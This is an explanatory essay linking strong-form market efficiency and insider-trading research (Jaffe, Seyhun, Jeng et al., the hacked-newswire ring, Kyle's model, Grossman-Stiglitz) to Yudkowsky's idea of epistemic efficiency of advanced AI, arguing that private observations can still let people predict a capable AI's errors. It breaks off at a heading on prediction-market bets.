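# Strong-form market efficiency, inside information and what people still know that an AI does not

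## Efficiency relative to what an observer knows

The efficient-market hypothesis is the claim that the prices of traded assets reflect the information available about them. If this is true of a piece of information, nobody can expect to profit by trading on it, because the price has already moved. The most demanding version of the hypothesis, strong-form efficiency, covers private information as well as public. Under strong-form efficiency, even a finance director who has read next week's earnings announcement could not expect to beat the market with it. Real stock markets are not strong-form efficient, since company insiders earn more on their trades than the risk would justify.

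Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, has applied the idea to artificial intelligence. He argues that we would be in roughly the same position with a sufficiently capable AI as an amateur investor is with a heavily traded share price. The AI would often be wrong, but we could not tell beforehand in which direction. The record of insiders suggests a limit to the comparison, because a person can reason far worse than the market or a machine and still have seen something that neither has taken into account. This applies even to a superhuman agent, meaning a system that outperforms every human in a stated domain, which may be as narrow as a board game.

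### Three forms of efficiency

The standard classification comes from the economist Eugene Fama. His 1970 paper *Efficient Capital Markets* calls a market efficient if its prices always "fully reflect" available information, and sorts tests of this idea by the information they examine. Weak-form efficiency covers only past prices, and rules out profit from studying price charts. Semi-strong efficiency also covers everything obviously public, such as earnings announcements and stock splits. Strong-form efficiency also covers information to which some investor or group has what Fama calls monopolistic access.

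Fama treated the strong form as a benchmark for judging how far real markets fall short, and did not expect it to be literally true. In 1970 he could find only two groups whose private access to information researchers had documented, corporate insiders and the specialists on the major exchanges. Specialists were dealers who could see customers' unfilled orders to buy or sell at a stated price, and they traded profitably on what they saw. They did not need to judge companies better than anyone else to have this advantage.

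Two decades later, Fama (1991), in *Efficient Capital Markets: II*, renamed the strong-form tests "tests for private information". He also conceded that the extreme version of the hypothesis is surely false, because gathering information and trading on it both cost money. A more sensible version holds that prices reflect information up to the point where acting on any more of it would cost more than it earned. That version allows for an analyst whose research pays for itself, but it accommodates an insider less easily, since she usually gets her information at little extra cost through a job she already has.

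### Abnormal returns and the joint-hypothesis problem

"Fully reflect" has no testable content until somebody specifies what a price that reflected everything would look like. Fama did this through expected returns. Write Φ for the information set at the start of a period, that is, everything the market has observed by then, and r for the return on a share over the period. The abnormal return is the actual return minus the return expected for the share's risk:

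z = r − E[r | Φ]

Efficiency with respect to Φ requires E[z | Φ] = 0. Fama calls this a "fair game", meaning that no trading rule using only information in Φ has an expected profit beyond the normal reward for risk.

To calculate z, a researcher needs a model of that normal reward. In 1970 Fama used a model developed by William Sharpe and John Lintner, in which a share's expected return is the risk-free interest rate plus beta times the market's return minus the risk-free rate, or risk-free rate + beta × (market return − risk-free rate). Beta measures how strongly the share moves with the market. Suppose the risk-free rate is 3%, the market returns 8%, and a share with a beta of 1.2 returns 12%. The model predicts 9%, so the abnormal return is 3 percentage points. But if the researcher has underestimated the risk and beta is really 1.8, the model predicts 12% and the abnormal return disappears.

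Every test of efficiency is also a test of some model of expected returns, so a surprising result may mean that the market is inefficient or that the model is wrong. This is called the joint-hypothesis problem. Fama says that market efficiency is not testable by itself. In *Eugene Fama*, a conversation with Walker, he says that you cannot claim that prices reflect all information unless you take a stance on what the price should be.

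The choice of benchmark has changed actual findings. Fama recounts that Richard Ippolito studied 143 American mutual funds over 1965–1984 and found that they beat the Sharpe-Lintner benchmark by 0.83% a year, after expenses but before sales charges. This looked like evidence that fund managers had private information. Edwin Elton, Martin Gruber and colleagues then studied funds over the same period using a benchmark that also allowed for smaller stocks and bonds, and found an abnormal return of minus 1.1% a year.

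Researchers can reduce this problem in several ways. Aswath Damodaran's textbook chapter *Market Efficiency* recommends checking whether a result survives a change of model. If it does, a real inefficiency becomes the more likely explanation. Measuring returns over short periods helps even more. An expected return of 9% a year is about 0.04% per trading day, so no plausible disagreement about risk can explain a share price that jumps 10% on the morning of an announcement. The problem mostly doesn't affect estimates that are not asset prices. A forecast of next month's sales, for example, includes no reward for bearing risk, and anyone can compare it directly with actual sales.

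### Epistemic efficiency

Yudkowsky's definition appears in *Epistemic and instrumental efficiency*, an entry on Arbital, a website that hosted explanations of mathematics and AI alignment. An agent is epistemically efficient relative to you, within a domain, if you cannot predict directional biases in its estimates. It is instrumentally efficient if you cannot think of a better way for it to get what it wants. An epistemically efficient agent can still make large errors, but you cannot state their direction in advance and be right on average.

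A superintelligence may not know the exact number of hydrogen atoms in a star, for example, but we should not expect it to overestimate the number by 10%. It could follow whatever reasoning led us to expect that error, and correct for it. Yudkowsky compares our position to that of someone who claims he can reliably predict 10% monthly changes in the stock prices of S&P 500 companies. Prices do change that much, sometimes in sharp corrections, but we rightly doubt that he predicted the changes.

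Yudkowsky and Nate Soares restated the idea in 2025, in the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The supplement's *Appreciating the Power of Intelligence* proposes the name "relative efficiency". Alice is epistemically efficient relative to Bob within a domain if Bob cannot predict any of her mistakes, even though her probabilities may be imperfect. The example now has advanced aliens estimating the number of hydrogen atoms in the Sun, instead of a superintelligence doing so for a star. We would not expect the aliens to guess 10% too low on the ground that they might overlook how light hydrogen atoms are, since they know this perfectly well.

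The new name is better because it makes the observer explicit. Magnus Carlsen's chess moves are efficient relative to nearly all human players but inefficient relative to the chess program Stockfish. *Market Efficiency* likewise says that a market can be efficient for some investors and not for others. Damodaran attributes this to differences in taxes and trading costs, but differences in what investors have observed have the same effect.

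In comments at Arbital, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano objected that few arguments about superintelligence depend on this property. He wrote that it amounts to being smarter than people in every way, whereas the systems under discussion are usually smarter in some ways, and that neither the safety problem nor the economic value of AI changes in kind at that threshold. He allowed that the threshold does matter for how hard it is for humans to do anything useful, so even on his view the concept is relevant to what people can still contribute once machines out-think them.

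### What the argument covers

The argument for epistemic efficiency is about thinking. Arbital's central premise begins "Any thought process we can use", and Arbital also requires the agent's hypothesis space to be at least as wide as ours, so that the truth is never a possibility that we can consider and the agent cannot. *If Anyone Builds It* similarly refers to "insights" that the aliens will already have included, and to gaps in skill.

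We may still be able to predict an agent's error when we have observed something it has not. Suppose an astronomer has just measured the star's mass with a new instrument and found it 10% lower than the accepted figure, and nobody has yet told the superintelligence. She can now predict that its estimate of the number of atoms in the star will be too high. Her reasoning is trivial, and the superintelligence could do it instantly if it had the measurement. Considering more hypotheses would not help, because the superintelligence may well have already considered that the star is 10% lighter and lack only the measurement that would favour it.

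Yudkowsky and Soares do not deny this. *More on Intelligence as Prediction and Steering*, also in the supplement, says that minds converge on the same predictions as they improve, provided they work from "the same starting information". A footnote in *If Anyone Builds It* allows that someone who knows something that market prices do not reflect might make money from it. The hydrogen example, however, does not show how large this exception might be.

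Fama noted in 1970 that a mutual fund could beat its benchmark because of "keener insight into the implications of publicly available information" or because it had exclusive access to some specific information. The first is a reasoning edge, which comes from drawing better conclusions from the same observations, and the second is an information edge, which comes from having observed more. Fama did not count studies of fund performance as strict tests of the strong form because fund returns alone do not separate the two.

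### The formal point

Let X be the quantity in question and F the agent's information set. Suppose the agent makes perfect use of F, so that its estimate is the conditional expectation

P = E[X | F]

and suppose that the agent and its observers start from the same probabilities. Take an observer whose information G lies wholly within F. Given all of F, the expected error X − P is zero, by the definition of P. The observer has only part of F, so she is averaging over cases in each of which the expected error is zero, and her answer must be zero as well:

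E[X − P | G] = 0

She cannot improve on the estimate, however clever she is. Now give an observer an extra signal S from outside F. For someone who holds both F and S, the expected error is

E[X − P | F, S] = E[X | F, S] − E[X | F]

This is zero only if S does not change the expectation of X once F is known. In general S does change it, and the observer can predict whether the estimate will be too high or too low.

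She does not need to know everything in F. It is enough that she can see P, which already sums up what F implies about the average value of X, and that S still changes her expectation of X after she has seen P. A person can therefore be ignorant of nearly everything a machine has taken into account and still correct it on one point, provided she is right that S lies outside F. If a secret has already leaked, for example, a trader who buys on it pays a price that already reflects it.

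Real agents do not reason perfectly. If the agent's actual estimate is Q instead of P, the advantage of an observer who holds F and S, and who reasons well, splits in two:

E[X | F, S] − Q = (E[X | F, S] − E[X | F]) + (E[X | F] − Q)

The first bracket is the information edge and the second is the reasoning edge. Making the agent smarter shrinks the second bracket towards zero but doesn't change the first unless the agent also observes more.

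### A share worth 140 or 60

Suppose a share will turn out to be worth either 140 or 60, with equal probability. Its price based on that information is 100. An insider has a signal that is right 90% of the time. If the signal is good, the share is worth 0.9 × 140 + 0.1 × 60 = 132 to her, so she expects the price to be 32 too low. If the signal is bad, the share is worth 68 to her, so she expects the price to be 32 too high.

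Suppose an AI agent now sets the estimate and sees indirect evidence about her signal, such as a burst of orders from her broker. If the evidence makes the agent 90% confident that her signal is good, its estimate becomes 0.9 × 132 + 0.1 × 68 = 125.6. Her edge falls from 32 to 6.4 without anyone telling the agent what her signal is.

| What the agent has observed, when her signal is good | Agent's estimate | Her estimate | Her edge |
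|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing that bears on the signal | 100 | 132 | 32 |
| Evidence that points to a good signal with 90% confidence | 125.6 | 132 | 6.4 |
| Evidence that wrongly points to a bad signal with 90% confidence | 74.4 | 132 | 57.6 |
| The signal itself | 132 | 132 | 0 |

If the agent has confidence q that her signal is good, her remaining edge is 64 × (1 − q), or 0.64 at 99% confidence. This is the best argument that private information will not protect people's advantage for long, because much of what we regard as private leaves traces, and a strong reasoner is good at interpreting them. The third row shows the risk of relying on those traces. Evidence that supports 90% confidence will mislead the agent one time in ten, and her edge is then larger than it was at the start. Averaged over both possibilities, a good signal is still worth about 11.5 to her.

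The example also shows how easy it is to mistake one kind of edge for the other. Suppose the agent's data had included the broker's orders, but the agent overlooked them and left its estimate at 100. The insider's advantage is still 32, but 25.6 of it is now a reasoning edge, which a better agent would remove without new observations, and only 6.4 is an information edge. Anyone who finds a person outperforming a model should therefore ask whether the model had the relevant data and failed to use it.

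Efficiency rules out an expected error that an observer can foresee, but the observer may still be able to predict the error's likely direction, because misses above and below the estimate need not be equally common. When the estimate has reached 132, the insider has no edge, but the share will still end up above that estimate nine times in ten. She would gain 8 in each of those cases and lose 72 in the tenth, for an average of zero. *If Anyone Builds It* makes the same point about the stock market, which rises on most days without offering free money, since a rarer and larger fall can balance many small rises.

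### A short proof that goes too far

Among the comments at Arbital is a brief argument that a superintelligence would be efficient at every task. It has two premises. The first is that an AI will not knowingly be biased, because it would correct any bias it knew about. The second is that predicting the remaining error in one's own predictions is itself a task, and one at which superintelligences are better than humans by definition. Suppose, then, that humans could predict some error in a superintelligence's estimates. By the second premise the superintelligence could predict it too, and by the first it would already have corrected it. That is a contradiction, so no such error exists. (The comment's last line concludes that a superintelligence cannot be "efficient" at any task, where the argument needs "inefficient".)

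With private information, the first premise still holds but the second fails. In the share example, an agent that estimates 100 is not knowingly biased, because its expected error is zero given everything it has observed. But the insider predicts an error of 32. The agent's superior intelligence does not help, because the best possible inference from F is still 100. So if an agent is defined as better at a task, that has to mean better given the same observations.

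The premise is doubtful even without private information. An agent can be better than people at predicting its own errors overall and still miss one that a person spots. The proof requires the agent to be at least as good in every instance, which is close to assuming the conclusion.

A narrower version holds. An agent that makes perfect use of its information set is efficient relative to every observer whose information lies within that set. This is the conditional-expectation result again, and it doesn't apply to an observer who has information outside the set.

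### Four questions for any case

People often claim to know better than a price or a machine, and they are often wrong, so it helps to ask the same questions about each claim. The first is what information the person had that the price or machine lacked. If nobody can name that information, the person's edge may have come from reasoning or luck.

The size of an information edge, in money or in accuracy, also matters, because a real edge may be too small to cover the cost of using it. In a stock market, the measured size depends on the model of expected returns.

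An insider's advantage over a market usually ends because she trades on it. Chicago Booth's *Eugene Fama, Efficient Markets, and the Nobel Prize* explains that traders who hold a favourable signal buy, bidding the price up until it reflects the signal. A forecasting model has no such mechanism built in. Its estimate stays the same until someone supplies the missing observation or the model infers it from something else, so an advantage over a model could in principle last much longer than one over a market.

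The last question is whether the knowledge made the price's error predictable to the person, which it does not always do. Someone who knows only that a court will rule on a company's patent tomorrow can forecast a large move in the share price but not its direction. They know that the current price is about to prove badly wrong, but this doesn't help them decide whether to buy or sell. Fama found a similar pattern in ordinary trading, where large daily price changes tend to follow other large ones, but with unpredictable sign.

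## Company insiders and stolen earnings news

Researchers have a good record of company insiders' trades because American law requires officers, directors and anyone who owns more than 10% of a company's stock to report their trades in it to the markets regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). The reports soon become public. In the years that the best-known studies cover, insiders had until ten days after the end of the month of the trade to file. Since 2002 they have had two business days. If markets were strong-form efficient, the shares that insiders bought would do no better afterwards than other shares of the same risk.

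The law also forbids insiders to trade while they hold "material" information, which is roughly anything a reasonable investor would consider important. A law-abiding finance director who has read next week's earnings will not trade until those earnings are public. We can therefore learn from reported trades what general familiarity with a company is worth, but much less about the value of a specific secret, where the evidence comes mostly from people who broke the law.

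### What insiders earn on the trades they report

Early researchers looked for months in which a company's insiders traded heavily in one direction. Jaffe (1974), in *Special Information and Insider Trading*, found that shares insiders had bought heavily later beat the market, and concluded that insiders have special information. He also found that outsiders could profit by copying the trades for months after the reports became public. This was more surprising because it would mean that prices failed to reflect published information as well as private information.

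In 1986 H. Nejat Seyhun examined about 60,000 insider trades from 1975 to 1981. He confirmed that insiders profit, but not that outsiders can profit by imitating them. In his 1991 review, Fama repeated Seyhun's explanation of why imitation had seemed profitable, which is an instance of the joint-hypothesis problem. Insiders do much of their buying in small companies, which had for years returned more than the Sharpe-Lintner model predicts. Anyone who copied the insiders would have earned that extra return whether or not the insiders knew anything. The explanation fits Jaffe's data imperfectly because, as Jeng, Metrick and Zeckhauser point out in *Estimating the Returns to Insider Trading* (2003), his sample contained only the largest companies on the New York Stock Exchange.

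Jeng and colleagues studied what insiders earn on their own trades. They collected 208,055 purchases and 350,174 sales by officers and directors between 1975 and 1996, and imagined a fund that bought every share the insiders bought, at that day's closing price and in proportion to the money they spent. The fund held each share for six months, because US law makes insiders hand over any profit from buying and selling within a shorter period. A second imaginary fund held everything the insiders sold. If the insiders sold on better information, the shares should do badly afterward, and this fund should earn a poor return.

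| | Shares insiders bought | Shares insiders sold |
|---|---|---|
| Annual return (whole market: 15.6%) | 26.3% | 15.9% |
| Abnormal return per month, adjusted for market risk | 0.68% | −0.17% |
| Adjusted also for company size, cheapness and recent price trend | 0.52% | −0.05% |
| Compared with a matched group of similar companies | 0.53% | −0.02% |

The purchases earned abnormal returns of more than 6% a year on every method. None of the figures for sales differs significantly from zero.

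The lower rows address the objection about risk. Insiders tend to buy small companies and companies whose shares are cheap relative to their accounting value, and both groups have historically done well. These habits, along with a somewhat higher beta, explain about a third of the amount by which the purchases beat the market. The rest remains after three quite different adjustments. Its timing is also hard to explain by risk. About a quarter of the abnormal return came within five trading days of the purchase and half within the first month, and it stopped growing after six months without reversing. A flaw in the risk adjustment would more likely produce a steady apparent profit for as long as the fund held the shares.

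Trading costs, which the figures in the table leave out, reduce the gain more. If buying and later selling a share costs 1% of its value in total, a fund that replaces its holdings every six months loses about 2% a year, which still leaves most of the gain. But the abnormal return over the first five days is only about 0.65%, so an insider could not profit from buying and selling within a week even if the law allowed it. An outsider who waits for the report also earns less than the insider, because most trades in the period studied became public more than 21 trading days after they took place. The remaining five months yielded about 1.5% to 2.4% before costs.

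The edge in large companies is harder to establish. Purchases in the smallest companies earned between 0.31% and 0.49% a month, depending on the method. For the largest companies the estimates run from 0.12% to 0.34%, and none is statistically distinguishable from zero. These estimates are imprecise, and Jeng and colleagues could not show that they are lower than those for small companies. There are still good reasons to expect a larger edge in small companies, where one manager can know a bigger share of what matters and fewer analysts are watching. If insiders in large companies do have an edge, it seems too small for this method to detect. The findings may also not hold in other countries. A study of Norwegian insiders from 1985 to 1992, which Jeng and colleagues cite, found no abnormal returns.

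Insiders' purchases cost other investors very little. They made up about 0.03% of all trading by value, so someone selling $10,000 of shares could expect to lose about 10 cents over the next six months because the buyer might be an insider.

An insider with an average gain of this size can predict the market's error in a single case only slightly better than chance. If a share's six-month return relative to its benchmark has a standard deviation of 25 percentage points, which is not unusual, an average edge of 3.5 points means that the insider's purchase beats the benchmark about 56% of the time. The market is not efficient relative to her, but she is still wrong about 44% of the time.

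### Why sales tell less than purchases

An officer who spends her own salary on more of her employer's stock is concentrating her savings in the company that already pays her. She has few reasons to do this unless she expects the shares to rise. She has more reasons to sell, because companies pay executives largely in stock and options, and a sensible executive sells some to spread her risk or buy a house. The average sale in the data was worth $123,100, four times the average purchase, and sales became especially common in later years as stock awards grew.

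If most insider sales have nothing to do with information, the informed ones will be hard to detect in an average. Suppose informed trades earn 10% and the rest earn nothing. If half of all purchases are informed, purchases as a group will earn 5%. If only one sale in twenty is informed, sales will earn 0.5%, which a statistical test is unlikely to detect.

Shares rose abnormally in the five days after the largest insider sales. Jeng and colleagues think the price was recovering after the sales themselves had temporarily pushed it down, rather than showing that the insiders were systematically wrong. After the smallest sales, which are too small to push the price down, shares had modest abnormal falls over the same number of days. We would expect this if some of the sellers knew something, although part of it may be the ordinary tendency of shares that have just risen to fall back.

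A better approach is to first separate the informed trades from the others. Cohen, Malloy and Pomorski (2012) did this for the years 1986–2007 in *Decoding Inside Information*. They called an insider routine if she had traded in the same calendar month for several years in a row, perhaps because she received a bonus every March. They called the others opportunistic. They sorted insiders at the start of each year using only past trades, so later returns could not affect the sorting.

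Two directors in their data, whose names have been changed, illustrate the idea. Mr Smith had sold stock every April and did so again in 1997, and the share price rose 3.2% over the next month. Mr Johnson, who had no regular pattern, sold in December. The next month the company reported earnings in line with analysts' forecasts but warned that customers were still leaving, and a week or so later it emerged that a state government was investigating the company. The shares fell 12.6% in the month after his sale.

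Across the whole sample, buying what opportunistic insiders bought and selling short what they sold earned an abnormal 0.82% a month, or 9.8% a year, when the researchers weighted companies by size. The same strategy with routine insiders earned nothing distinguishable from zero. More than half of the improvement came from sales, which suggests that some insider sales carry information and that the routine ones had hidden it in the earlier null result. The 0.82% estimate is only just statistically significant (a t-statistic of 2.15). When the researchers weighted all companies equally, the return rose to 1.80% and the statistical evidence was much stronger, so much of the edge seems to come from smaller companies here as well. However, Cohen and colleagues report that opportunistic trades beat routine ones in large companies too.

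These insiders' trades predicted how the share price would react to later earnings announcements, managers' forecasts and changes in analysts' recommendations, whereas routine trades predicted none of these. The best-informed were lower-ranking insiders, rather than chief executives or finance directors. They lived near the company and had been with it for a long time, often at firms that operated in only one state. They seem to have built up their information advantage from many small observations.

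Some of insiders' advantage may come from interpreting public information better. *Trading ahead of barbarians’ arrival at the gate*, a study of insiders who trade before activist investors appear at their company, argues that these insiders do not know the activists are coming. Instead, they read public signals, such as unusual trading in the shares, better than outsiders can because they know their own firm's fundamentals. An outsider with the same knowledge might read the signals equally well, so what looks like better reasoning about public data can rest on private information.

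### Trades that nobody reports

Opportunistic insiders were more likely than routine ones to face action by the SEC later, so insiders' filings evidently include some illegal trades. But people who trade on a planned takeover seldom report their trades. Lisa Meulbroek's 1992 paper *An Empirical Analysis of Illegal Insider Trading* instead used the SEC's data on illegal trades. On the days when the insiders traded, the share price moved abnormally by about 3% on average. Almost half of the rise that typically precedes a takeover announcement took place on those days.

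By comparison, shares that insiders bought legally gained about 0.13% a day over the following week. But the two figures measure different things. Meulbroek's 3% is how far the price moved on the day of the trade, a move the insider would rather have avoided. The insider profited only from the part of the news that the price did not yet reflect.

The 3% may overstate the effect of the insiders' buying, because other people may have been buying on the same rumour and the SEC is more likely to notice trades that coincide with a jump in the price. In *Does Insider Trading Really Move Stock Prices?*, Chakravarty and McConnell (1999) studied the trades of Ivan Boesky, a financier who later confessed to insider trading. He had bought shares in the food company Carnation shortly before Nestlé acquired it in 1984. The study could not distinguish the effect of his purchases on the price from that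 of purchases by people without inside information.

### Earnings releases read before publication

Researchers know that most illegal insiders traded but can only guess what those insiders had read, and they never see the secrets on which an insider chose not to trade. One criminal scheme lets researchers avoid both problems. American companies usually upload their earnings releases to a commercial newswire during the day, and the newswire publishes them after the stock market closes at 4 p.m. Between 2010 and 2015, a group of Russian and Ukrainian hackers broke into the three largest newswires, PR Newswire, Marketwired and Business Wire, and sold the unpublished releases to a ring of traders, who then had a few hours to act. Many of the traders belonged to the hackers' families or social circles and used ordinary personal brokerage accounts. Together the traders made more than $100 million.

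Akey, Grégoire and Martineau (2022), in *Price revelation from insider trading*, used the scheme as a natural experiment. The hackers gained and lost access to different newswires at different times, and a company normally uses only one newswire. The researchers could therefore compare announcements the ring could read in advance with those it could not, including announcements by the same company in other quarters. Surprises were no larger in the exposed announcements, which suggests that the hackers had not chosen newswires based on which companies used them.

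Two of the trades show how large the errors in the price could be. On 17 October 2013 the ring bought shares in Align Technology, which makes dental aligners, at around $45. The company published its earnings that evening, and the shares closed the next day at $57.98. On 23 April 2013 the ring bet against Edwards Lifesciences at around $84, and the shares closed the next day at $64.60. In each case the price was wrong by roughly a quarter, and the traders knew in which direction. They didn't need to understand either business better than the analysts who covered it.

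The researchers measured how much news had leaked into prices by looking at the overnight jump, which should be smaller if the ring's trading had already moved the price that afternoon. In Akey and colleagues' 2019 draft, when a company's earnings per share beat the forecast by 1% of the share price, its shares normally rose by about 1.44% overnight. When the ring had access to the newswire, they rose by about 1.20%, roughly a sixth less. Other versions of the calculation put the reduction close to 15%, the figure in the published paper.

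Several details suggest that the missing part of the price response had come before the announcement. Share-price movements on the afternoon before an announcement predicted the coming surprise almost three times as strongly when the ring had access to the release. Movements that morning, when most of the releases had not yet been uploaded, did not show this pattern. By the close of the next day, share prices had responded to the news by the same total amount whether or not the ring had access.

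The 15% figure is an average over every announcement the ring could have read, including many it ignored, so *Price Revelation from Insider Trading*, the researchers' summary on CLS Blue Sky Blog, calls it a lower bound. In lecture slides from 2026, Akey and colleagues put the reduction at up to 50% for the trades that appear in the SEC's cases. That number is probably too high, because those trades differed from the rest in observable ways and prosecutors may have chosen the ones easiest to prove.

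The ring preferred large, easily traded companies with many analysts, and the effect on prices shows up only in companies with heavy institutional ownership and at least five analyst forecasts. It also preferred releases in which the figures and the wording pointed in the same direction. This was sensible, since even someone who has read an earnings release can misjudge how the market will react to it. The company in Mr Johnson's case met its earnings forecast, so a thief who had stolen only the earnings figure would have seen no reason to sell, but its shares fell by more than 5% that day because of what it said about its customers.

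Other traders helped move the price to reflect the news without knowing what it was. In the 2019 draft, trading volume on exposed afternoons was about 3% higher than usual, and professional trading followed small investors' trading more closely than it normally does in the afternoon. In the few cases where the ring's individual trades are known, the total rise in volume was far larger than the ring could have produced alone. The researchers think professionals noticed the unusual orders and traded in the same direction. They could not observe which way the professionals traded, so this is a plausible guess.

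Each of these advantages lasted only until the company published its news. The scheme ended after one of the hackers was arrested in Mexico and the SEC, together with the brokerage industry's own regulator, developed software to look for suspicious trades ahead of announcements. The traders had spread their orders over many accounts, but the account owners turned out to be relatives and friends.

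### How the order moves the price

The economist Albert Kyle's 1985 paper *Continuous Auctions and Insider Trading* gives the standard explanation of how inside information gets into a price, and why only part of it does. His simplest model has a single round of trading and three kinds of participant. An insider knows what the share will turn out to be worth. Noise traders buy or sell for reasons unrelated to its value, such as needing cash. A market maker sees only their combined order, fills it, and sets the price at the share's expected value given that order. Competition with other market makers keeps him from charging more.

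Call the share's eventual value v and its price before trading p₀. The standard deviation of v around p₀ is σᵥ. Write x for the insider's order and u for the noise traders' combined order, which averages zero and has a standard deviation of σᵤ. Negative orders are sales, and both v and u follow normal distributions. The market maker sees y = x + u, without knowing how it divides. Suppose he uses a simple rule:

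p = p₀ + λy

Here λ (lambda) is the amount by which each additional share ordered moves the price. The insider does not know u, but it averages zero, so her expected profit from an order of x shares is

(v − p₀ − λx) × x

A larger order earns her margin on more shares but also shrinks the margin. The best compromise is

x = (v − p₀) / 2λ

The market maker understands this. He knows that a large total order may reflect good news or may be noise, and he sets λ so that the price equals the average value of v for every total order he might see. The two conditions fit together at only one value:

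λ = σᵥ / 2σᵤ

Each share traded moves the price more when there is more for an insider to know, and less when there is more noise trading to conceal her orders.

Let σᵥ be $10 and σᵤ be 1,000 shares. Then λ is 10 / 2,000, or half a cent per share. An insider who knows that the share is worth $10 more than its price buys 1,000 shares. What happens next depends on the noise traders:

| Noise traders' combined order | Total order the market maker sees | Change in price | Insider's profit |
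|---|---|---|---|
| Sell 1,000 | 0 | 0 | $10,000 |
| None | Buy 1,000 | +$5 | $5,000 |
| Buy 1,000 | Buy 2,000 | +$10 | 0 |

Her expected profit is $5,000, which is also her average profit across all the values the share might have. If she ordered 2,000 shares instead, she would push the price up by $10 on average, and her expected profit would be zero. The market maker breaks even, so the $5,000 comes from the noise traders, who on average buy at prices that are slightly too high and sell at prices that are slightly too low.

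On average, the price moves half of the distance to the true value. The order reduces the variance from 100 to 50, which removes half of the market's uncertainty. This fraction does not depend on the numbers chosen. If the noise doubles to 2,000 shares, the insider trades twice as much and makes $10,000, but the price still reflects half of her information.

Even after her own trade has moved the price, the insider can still predict the market maker's error, which nobody who sees only the total order can do. If she knows the share is worth $10 more than the old price, she expects the new price to be $5 too low.

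The model can also explain the Boesky result. The market maker cannot tell whose order he is filling, so each share an insider buys raises the price by the same half a cent as a share anyone else buys. Insiders' orders differ from others only in that they tend to push the price in the right direction. A test that compares the price impact of individual purchases should therefore find no difference, even if insiders do a great deal to correct the price.

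The match between Kyle's half and the figure of up to 50% from the hacked releases is probably a coincidence. The circumstances do resemble his single round, because the ring's information expired within hours. But his model has one insider with unlimited money, and the ring had many traders, some of whom may have run short of money. The researchers also found mixed evidence of a response from market makers. The gap between the prices at which traders actually bought and sold widened when the ring was active, which suggests that market makers sensed something, but direct estimates of λ did not rise.

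In the full version of the model, the insider trades over many rounds and splits her order into small pieces to avoid giving herself away. As the rounds become very frequent, her expected profit rises to twice what she would earn in a single round, and the price does not fully reflect her information until the end of trading.

### Why anyone trades with an insider

This model depends heavily on noise traders. Paul Milgrom and Nancy Stokey showed why in their 1982 paper *Information, Trade and Common Knowledge*. Suppose that everyone is rational, started from the same probabilities, and already holds the investments that suit their needs. Suppose also that it is common knowledge that both sides of a proposed trade want to make it, meaning that each knows it, each knows that the other knows it, and so on. Then private information alone cannot give them a reason to trade. This result is known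 as the no-trade theorem.

The share from the previous section, which is worth either 140 or 60, shows why. Its price is 100, and it is worth 132 to an insider with a good signal. She offers a shareholder 110 for one share. He has no signal of his own and no need for cash, and the offer is 10 above the price. But she would not make it if her signal were bad, because the share would then be worth only 68 to her. He can therefore infer from the offer that the share is worth 132, and he keeps it. He would refuse 120 or 131 for the same reason. He will sell at 132, but she gains nothing at that price.

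In practice, insiders find counterparties because people often need to trade for reasons unrelated to information, such as retiring or rebalancing a pension fund. Some also disagree about probabilities or are overconfident, both of which the theorem excludes. Company insiders are themselves a good source of uninformed orders. Cohen and colleagues found signs that institutional investors take the other side of routine insiders' trades, but tend to follow opportunistic trades in the quarter after they are made.

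The number of people trading for unrelated reasons limits what an insider can earn. She earns nothing in the market from even a perfect secret about a share that nobody else wants to trade. A market in which everyone is sophisticated could therefore be a poor place to extract private information, because people who have it cannot find anyone to trade with.

### What happens when information costs money

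So far the insider has been given her information for free, but an analyst has to spend time or money to get it. Sanford Grossman and Joseph Stiglitz argued in *On the Impossibility of Informationally Efficient Markets* (1980) that prices therefore cannot reveal everything. If they did, nobody could recover the cost of research, so nobody would do any. But then prices would contain no information, and the first person to do some research would make a large profit. The market has to settle in between, with prices wrong by just enough that trading on the errors covers the cost of the research that corrects them.

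Their model differs from Kyle's, but his numbers can illustrate the argument. Suppose several traders, instead of one, learn the share's true value and compete with one another. With N of them, each expects to earn σᵥσᵤ / ((N + 1)√N), and their trading removes a fraction N / (N + 1) of the uncertainty about that value.

| Informed traders | Expected profit of each | Share of the uncertainty that the price absorbs |
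|---|---|---|
| 1 | $5,000 | 50% |
| 2 | $2,357 | 67% |
| 3 | $1,443 | 75% |
| 4 | $1,000 | 80% |
| 20 | $106 | 95% |

If the research costs $2,000, two traders will pay for it. A third would reduce each trader's profit before research costs to $1,443, which is less than the research costs, so the price reflects only two-thirds of the information. If the cost falls to $100, twenty traders can profit and the price reflects 95%. Cheaper research makes the price more accurate, but some uncertainty remains as long as the research costs anything.

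The hacked releases cost little compared with the profit traders could make from them, and prosecutors believed that more than a hundred people had access to them. If a hundred traders had traded on the same release in the way the model assumes, the price would have reflected about 99% of the news before publication. It reflected far less, even in the cases that reached court. The ring's members had limited money, traded on only some of the releases and had reason to avoid attention.

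Company insiders' knowledge stays out of the share price largely because few people share it and the law forbids them to trade on the most valuable part. The cost of research cannot be the reason, since insiders get this knowledge through their jobs. A planned merger can stay out of the price for weeks while dozens of executives, bankers and lawyers know about it, as long as they all obey the law.

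## Prediction-market bets by people who knew the outcome

On a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay a fixed sum if some event happens and nothing if it doesn't. These markets now let people with no connection to a listed company trade on inside information, such as a soldier who knows about a planned raid or friends who know about a singer's engagement.

The best-documented cases come from Polymarket, where a public blockchain records every trade. Researchers can see what each account bought, when, and at what price, but because traders use pseudonyms, they usually cannot tell who owned an account or what that person knew.

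### Reading a price as a probability

A winning share on Polymarket pays one dollar, in a digital currency pegged to the dollar. Polymarket shows prices as percentages. A "Yes" share shown at 25% costs 25 cents, in an example from the *Complaint for Injunctive and Other Equitable Relief, and for Civil Monetary Penalties* (2026) by the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates derivatives in the United States.

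If the share costs p and the event has probability q, a buyer expects to make q − p per share. Traders have a reason to buy if they think q is higher than p and to sell if they think it is lower, so the price should settle near the probability that traders collectively assign to the event. Fees and a taste for long shots can distort the price, but these effects seem small. Qin and Yang (2026), in *Polymarket-v1 Database*, compared prices with payouts for trades from November 2022 to April 2026. Shares that cost less than 10 cents averaged 5.2 cents and paid out an average of 5.0 cents. Those that cost between 80 and 90 cents averaged 85.2 cents and paid out 86.2. The joint-hypothesis problem is also mild here, because a contract that lasts a few weeks carries little reward for risk.

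Prices can be accurate on average and still be far from strong-form efficient. Suppose 100 contracts each trade at 7 cents, and seven of them will pay $1 while the rest pay nothing. Nobody who knows only the prices can expect to profit, but someone who knows which seven will pay can buy them for 7 cents each and collect $1 on each.

### The soldier and the raid on Caracas

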